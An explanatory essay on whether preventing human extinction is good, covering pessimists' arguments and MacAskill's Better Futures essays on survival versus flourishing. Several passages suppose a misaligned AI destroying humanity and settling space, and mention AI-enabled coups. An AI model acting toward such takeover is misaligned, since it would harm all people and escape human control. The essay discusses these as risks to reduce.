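Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer three reasons why even people who think human settlement of space would be bad might want to prevent extinction. One is that others might settle space if humans go extinct. Another species could develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that life on Earth has left, and aliens might settle the region that humans would have settled.

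Let human settlement be worth −1. Let *p* be the probability that someone else settles space if humans die out, and *x* the number of times worse their settlement would be. Extinction then has an expected value of −*px*, and survival is the lesser evil only if

**−1 > −*px*, which means *x* > 1/*p***

If *p* is 0.5, the others must be more than twice as bad as humans. They would also start millions or billions of years later and reach less of the universe. If they could settle only 80% as much of it, they must be more than 2.5 times as bad in each region they settled.

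In *Supplement*, a companion to the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill (2026) thinks that another species on Earth would more likely than not develop civilisation if *Homo sapiens* died out. He thinks there is perhaps about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If we treat both chances as 50% and assume that the new Earth civilisation would settle space, *p* is 75% and *x* need only exceed 1.33.

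Riché puts the share of resources that other civilisations would recover at 84% or more, which lowers the threshold to about 1.19. His figure relies on evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. He accepts that the figure does not hold if only the effects you cause count. Even if *p* is high, our survival makes little difference either way if other civilisations are about as good or bad as ours, because *x* is then close to 1.

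Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilisations to be worse by our standards, because the values we would hold after reflection probably depend partly on human culture and brains. But a civilisation with very different values might create less of both the good and the bad we care about. The table below applies their reasoning to invented numbers, with the other civilisation creating half as much good per unit of bad as ours.

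| Who settles space | Good | Bad | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Others, with the same total | 25 | 75 | −50 |
| Others, with half the total | 12.5 | 37.5 | −25 |

With *p* at 0.5, extinction is worth −25 if the others create the same total, so humanity's survival, at −20, is better. If they create half the total, extinction is worth −12.5 and is better than survival. Someone who counts only the bad prefers extinction in both cases, because half of 75 is less than 60. The argument therefore works better on people who expect a poor balance of good and bad than on people who care only about suffering, even though those who care only about suffering are the most pessimistic about settlement.

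Humans are the only potential space settlers we can study. They have extended moral concern to strangers and, to some extent, to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. We cannot tell from one example with such a mixed record whether *x* is 0.5 or 5.

A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, is a special case because it would probably settle space after destroying humanity. That makes *p* close to 1, so the argument works even if the AI is only slightly worse than humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would prefer settlement guided by human values, because an AI with arbitrary goals would probably be indifferent to the digital minds it created. The critic very tentatively finds it plausible that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's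 *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), settlement by either humans or a misaligned AI could produce suffering on a cosmic scale.

### Relieving suffering that already exists

The universe may already contain suffering that only an advanced civilisation could relieve. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering, says it would be naive to assume that a negative utilitarian should welcome human extinction. Only humans or their successors could end the suffering in nature on Earth, and they might one day take responsibility for a much larger region of the universe.

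But survivors could also spread wildlife to other planets or simulate it. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they would fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife would add, in expectation, as much wildlife as there is on Earth.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough calculation for the universe as a whole, using what they call wild guesses:

- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about after reflection.
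- If it does, 25% of altruistic effort goes into reducing what is bad for them.
- Future agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic goals as on goals directly opposed to ours.
- A unit of effort relieves as much suffering as a unit of opposed effort creates.

For every unit of opposed effort there are 40 altruistic units, which relieve 0.2 × 0.25 × 40 = 2 units of suffering, so humanity would relieve twice as much suffering as it created. The critic accepts the other guesses but thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1, because the values that spread most successfully will probably favour more life even when it brings more suffering. At that ratio, humanity would relieve at most 0.2 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.5 units for each unit it created. Break-even is at 20 to 1, and nobody knows whether the real ratio would be above or below that.

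The result depends as much on the other guesses. If the chance that the universe contains such beings is 10% instead of 20%, even a ratio of 40 to 1 only breaks even. The calculation also leaves out suffering that arises as a side effect. If side effects created as much new suffering as deliberate cruelty did, they would cancel the whole benefit at 40 to 1.

### Fewer catastrophes and more cooperation

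The third reason is that work to prevent extinction from pandemics and nuclear war also prevents lesser catastrophes. These events are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. A lesser catastrophe could still leave survivors with crueller values, or push hostile countries into a reckless race to develop AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction. Christiano is more hopeful, and thinks a rebuilt civilisation would regain most of its potential to do good.

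Work to prevent extinction can also promote peace and cooperation. Countries that share disease surveillance or limit nuclear weapons have less reason to fear each other, and they may handle later technologies more carefully.

The critic agrees that these effects are valuable, but points out that people who mainly want more cooperation can work on it directly. The most efficient way to prevent extinction is unlikely to be the most efficient way to prevent war. This is an objection to prioritizing extinction prevention, and it leaves open whether preventing extinction is good overall. For a pessimist, though, the side effects may be too small to make the total positive. If survival is worth −1 and the side effects are worth +0.5, the total is still −0.5. The benefit of preventing lesser catastrophes is also small for work on misaligned AI, which is more likely to cause complete extinction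 than a partial collapse.

Suffering-focused writers have come to cautious conclusions. Lukas Gloor, a researcher on s-risks, finds the overall effect of reducing extinction risk hard to assess. He considers most work against extinction unpromising and some of it possibly harmful, but makes an exception for AI alignment. Tomasik once hoped that preventing catastrophes might be good even for negative utilitarians. He became less hopeful because some of the risks, such as malicious biotechnology, have a substantial chance of killing everyone if they kill people on a large scale. He stopped supporting work on extinction risks other than AI, and advises negative utilitarians to choose projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

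### Why pessimists oppose raising the risk

None of this leads the critic to favour increasing the risk of extinction. Trying to do so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and it would betray people with other values, whose cooperation that cause needs. Given moral uncertainty, even someone who thinks a lexical view is probably right should still hesitate to destroy everything that other plausible views consider valuable. Many moral theories would also condemn causing extinction far more strongly than failing to prevent it.

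Trying to cause human extinction could also bring about the outcome that pessimists most want to avoid. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, even by accident, and that even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement does not expect this to happen. Any other route would involve violence or disaster, and if some people survived, their descendants might build a harsher civilisation and take it into space. Suffering-focused writers would rather reduce s-risks, which the Center on Long-Term Risk considers a plausible priority for people with many different values, including those who hope for a long and happy future.

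## Better Futures: improving the future compared with surviving

Reducing s-risks is one way to improve the future without changing the probability of extinction. The *Better Futures* essays are mainly about another way, turning good futures into much better ones. Their main author, MacAskill, thinks humanity will probably survive this century but then create only a small fraction of the value it could. If so, trajectory changes (lasting changes in how good the future is if civilisation survives) might matter at least as much as survival.

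### Surviving and Flourishing

In the supplement to the essays, MacAskill and his co-author Phil Trammell split the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving, or S, is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of roughly zero value. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. Extinction has a value of 0. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. Futures without survival add almost nothing to the total, so

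**expected value of the future ≈ S × F**

S is the chance that the future's value is not close to zero, which is not exactly the same as the chance of avoiding extinction. If an AI with worthless goals took over and left a few humans alive, that would count as a failure to survive. Even a future full of suffering would count as survival, because its value is far from zero, so s-risks lower F rather than S.

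Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

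The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. The first three rows below use MacAskill and Trammell's figures, and the last two use invented ones.

| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

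Flourishing has more room for improvement whenever S is greater than F. MacAskill (2025) said in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which introduced the series, that the argument fails for people who think a catastrophe is very likely. A reader who works on AI alignment objected that the risk from AI is far above 10%. But even if the risk is 50%, the ratio is 9 when F is 10%.

Another reader pointed out that humanity could survive this century and still die out in a later one. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. If humanity had only a 50% chance of surviving later centuries, the gains of 0.02 and 0.72 would shrink to 0.01 and 0.36, and the ratio would still be 36.

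The basic model also overstates the value of preventing a catastrophe, because the worlds that need saving are probably worse than average. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world.

| State of the world | Risk of catastrophe | F |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run | 38% | 1% |

The average risk is 20% and the average F is 10%. Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we had not prevented it. Such a catastrophe was 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so the probability that we live there rises from 50% to 95%. Expected F falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what it first seemed.

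This effect is weaker if danger and progress have the same causes. One reader argued that competition between companies and countries increases the risk from AI but has also driven much of human development. Another thought the risk depends mostly on how hard AI is to align, which is weak evidence about how well run the world is. MacAskill answered that in a well-run world, someone else would probably have prevented the catastrophe anyway.

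### Why most futures might fall far short

In this model, a future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Putting F at 10% is therefore a bold claim, because it implies that an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than certain survival with an unknown future. Someone who accepts this could still think it wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf.

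In the second essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend this claim by imagining a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with no war and very little suffering. On the total view, this society might be billions of times less valuable than a galaxy full of flourishing lives, though many people would call it nearly perfect. No choice its citizens make is safe on every reasonable moral view. They might own digital minds that deserve freedom, or give those minds the vote and soon lose control of society to them. They might also be wrong about whether bliss is all that makes a life good.

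History suggests that people can easily overlook such mistakes. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. Today's world looks like a moral catastrophe from many points of view, whether because of factory farming, abortion, extreme inequality or the loss of religious faith. These views can't all be right, but if any one of them is, most people are overlooking something terrible.

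One serious flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future if the future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider five independent factors that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, which is about 6.5% of the 0.48 or so scored by a near-best future at the 99.9th percentile.

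This result assumes that the factors are independent. If wiser societies tended to do better on every factor, the average would be higher. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the average product is 1/6, or about 17% of the best possible value. MacAskill recognises that this somewhat supports putting a single decision-maker in charge, but he remains torn between centralised and decentralised power.

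The essay also discusses which theories of value would make a near-best future easy to reach. On theories where value grows in proportion to the resources used well, reaching one is very hard. The reachable universe has about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using every galaxy would not be enough either, because the best use of matter and energy is probably far better than almost any other.

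An upper limit on value may make a theory more forgiving, but only if humanity's contribution is large enough for the limit to matter. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may be infinite and full of other civilisations, that contribution is too small. The limit could instead apply to the value of the difference humanity makes. On one version, good and bad things have separate limits, and the good in a single common-sense utopia reaches at least half its limit. Suppose a civilisation settles 10²² stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. Those bad things then take up one star system's worth of resources, which is enough to cancel half the maximum good.

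If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a wide range of futures can be nearly as good as the best. But this version also has the strange implication that if good and bad exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, adding one small utopia would raise the total from the value of extinction to nearly the highest possible value. And if good has a low limit while bad has none, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore note that the plausible theory on which near-best futures are easiest to reach is also unusually likely to favour extinction.

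### Whether people would find the best futures anyway

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim for it. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), the third essay in Forethought's Better Futures series, gives the example of flight: very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Future people might likewise work out what is best and pursue it.

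Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will do this. People with different values now agree that health and wealth are good, but mainly because both help with almost any goal. Once technology can provide both to everyone, a civilisation devoted to pleasure may look nothing like one devoted to satisfying preferences. Further reflection might make people's values diverge, just as two walkers who start together in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

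Past moral progress is also weak evidence that people will eventually agree. We judge past moral changes by the values they gave us, so they would look like progress whatever direction they had taken. Much of this progress happened because mistreated groups protested or went on strike. Chickens can't do that, designers could make digital minds that never complain, and people who never come to exist can't object.

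AI advisers could correct factual errors and find new moral arguments, but people might ignore the advice or choose advisers who share their starting assumptions. People might also give more to altruistic causes once they are rich enough to have everything they want for themselves. But Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of the income their wealth could produce. Some selfish desires, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, may have no limit.

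Another difficulty is that most people are unlikely to both discover the best values and act on them, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, they may be so alien to us that people avoid learning them, or learn them and do not care. If there are none, people who reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future. If one group wants to fill distant galaxies with happy lives and another wants to keep the nearest stars wild, each can have almost everything it wants. Trade helps less when everyone wants the same resources for different purposes. If ten equally powerful groups each want every galaxy and only one has the right values, that group may get a tenth of the galaxies and the future may be worth about 0.1.

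Extortion is another problem. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026 took the essay to imply that threats could consume most of the future's value. At the top of MacAskill's range, suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, so threats that turn 1% of resources into suffering could cancel the happiness produced by 10%.

MacAskill once put F below 1%. The arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer study lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. The essays give good reasons to think that F is well below 100%, but this range is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

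### How present choices could last

Most attempts to shape the distant future fail because later events undo them, as when rulers die, rivals invade or new ideas replace old ones. The fourth essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, argues that this may soon change as people gain more control over the future and fewer disruptions overturn their decisions.

AI could enforce rules long after the people who wrote them had died. Carl Shulman imagines AI police upholding the same treaties for billions of years. The first settlers to reach other star systems might hold them against any later arrival, so decisions about who may claim space could determine who controls almost everything. A generation that can design its descendants could give them values they would never want to change. These mechanisms could also preserve a terrible future. They make early choices important, but don't make those choices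 more likely to be good.

In a March 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that extinction is certainly permanent, whereas better values could easily fade unless something locks them in soon. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was considerably more likely than extinction, while the first participant guessed that extinction was at least as likely.

Some of the actions in the fifth essay, *How to Make the Future Better*, would keep options open. Governments could guard against AI-enabled coups, make important agreements explicitly temporary, and slow AI's rapid self-improvement. Other actions would steer society more directly, through better group decisions, rules for allocating space, rights for digital minds, and AI with values that would lead to a good future even if humans lost control.

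Much of this concerns technology that does not exist yet, so MacAskill and Trammell suggest starting with smaller versions of the same problems. For example, rules for mining asteroids might set a precedent for dividing up other star systems. MacAskill aims for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low and people with many different values can think carefully about where to go next. He does not want to choose an ideal society now.

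### What the model leaves open about the sign

The arguments for a low F show that most futures fall far below the best one, but not that F is above zero. MacAskill and Trammell assume that it is, and if F is negative, raising S makes the future worse.

An invented case shows that a narrow target is compatible with either sign. Suppose that, given survival, there is a 10% chance of the best feasible future, a 60% chance of a future worth 0.05 and a 30% chance of one worth −0.5. Then

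**F = 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.15 = −0.02**

With S at 80%, the expected value of the future is −0.016. Removing all risk of catastrophe would lower it to −0.02. Suppose a trajectory change moves five percentage points of probability from the worst future to the middle one, leaving the probability of the best future unchanged. F becomes 0.10 + 0.0325 − 0.125 = +0.0075, so preventing extinction now increases expected value instead of reducing it.

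The selection effect can also change the sign of expected F. If F in the badly run world were −2% instead of +1%, average F would still be positive, at 8.5%. But after learning that we had prevented a catastrophe, we would expect F to be 0.95 × (−2%) + 0.05 × 19% = −0.95%. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge in a footnote that, for this reason, preventing a catastrophe could be bad even if the future is better than extinction in expectation.

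The model of value as a product of factors can't show whether the future is good or bad, because every factor lies between 0 and 1, so the product can't be negative. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, calls this a major mistake, since humanity could easily produce futures with negative value. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so a future that was terrible in two ways could score as good. To determine whether the future's value is positive or negative, a model would have to add up the good and the bad separately.

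In April 2026, Moorhouse agreed with a reader that the series does not discuss negative futures. He said that he and MacAskill left them out to make a more focused argument about improving good futures, not because they thought negative futures were "worth ignoring, or very unlikely in absolute terms". He also warned against treating a future with a score near zero as empty, since a world worth one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible future could still contain far more joy and freedom than today's.

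Another reader argued that improving the future is good even if survival is bad. MacAskill agreed with the main point but was less worried by the reader's example of wild animals. The Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he expects digital minds in our solar system alone to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one. The uncertainty about whether the future is good or bad would then be about digital minds rather than wild animals.

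### Whether anyone can improve the future on purpose

MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of poor futures has about 100 times the scale of the problem of not surviving. They also guess that it is 10 to 100 times as neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so a similar effort achieves that much less. By these guesses, work on flourishing is between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. MacAskill claims only that the two are of roughly similar value. He calls tractability "the strongest argument against the better futures perspective" in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*. If work on flourishing were instead 100,000 times less tractable, it would be 10 to 100 times less valuable than work on survival.

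There are good reasons to be pessimistic about improving the future. Almost everyone wants to survive. Judging by the value that the US government places on a life, Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying. Few people feel as strongly about how distant galaxies are used, and some would oppose rights for digital minds because those rights would leave them worse off. One country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for space may need international agreement. Superintelligent AI could also arrive before new research has time to make a difference.

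On the other side, MacAskill and Trammell note that a decade ago it seemed very little could be done about dangerous AI or engineered pandemics. Researchers and new organisations then made both problems more tractable. MacAskill and Trammell also doubt that tractability varies as much as scale. If every doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem, each doubling would solve only 1% of a problem ten times less tractable. Solving 10% of that problem would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources.

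That argument assumes that more effort brings some progress, but effort to improve the future could also make it worse. Giving digital minds equal rights might prevent enormous suffering, but it might also give control of the future to beings whose values we would reject. David Manheim (2025), in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, cites the complexity of long-term trajectories, the lack of evidence and the difficulty of finding robust interventions. He concludes that improving the future is "significantly less tractable" than reducing existential risk, partly because we have a good idea of where that risk comes from.

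Manheim wrote this for the Forum's debate in March 2025. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) asked people to vote on whether extra effort does more good by lowering the chance of extinction or by raising the value of futures in which we survive. One voter favoured preventing extinction, mainly because they were pessimistic about tractability. Another saw no value in bringing future beings into existence for their own sake. This voter favoured improving the future because it could affect astronomically many beings, whereas they thought preventing extinction would save only the billions of people alive at the time.

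Some participants questioned the choice between survival and quality. One complained that few interventions clearly affect only one of them, and worried that publicly debating the trade-off would put off potential allies. Another pointed out that if extinction means the end of all Earth-originating civilisation, most AI safety work is an attempt to improve the future, because a misaligned AI could carry on a civilisation without us.

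Readers also asked Moorhouse why anyone should aim for the best futures if humanity will probably miss them. The philosopher Gerald Gaus has argued that pursuing an ideal society can lead people away from improvements within reach. Moorhouse hopes that mostly the same actions, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, will serve both aims.

This overlap is useful to anyone unsure whether the future is good or bad in expectation. In the invented case with F at −0.02, raising S alone from 80% to 85% lowers the expected value of the future from −0.016 to −0.017. An action that also moved five percentage points of probability from the worst future to the middle one would raise the expected value to 0.85 × 0.0075, or about +0.006.
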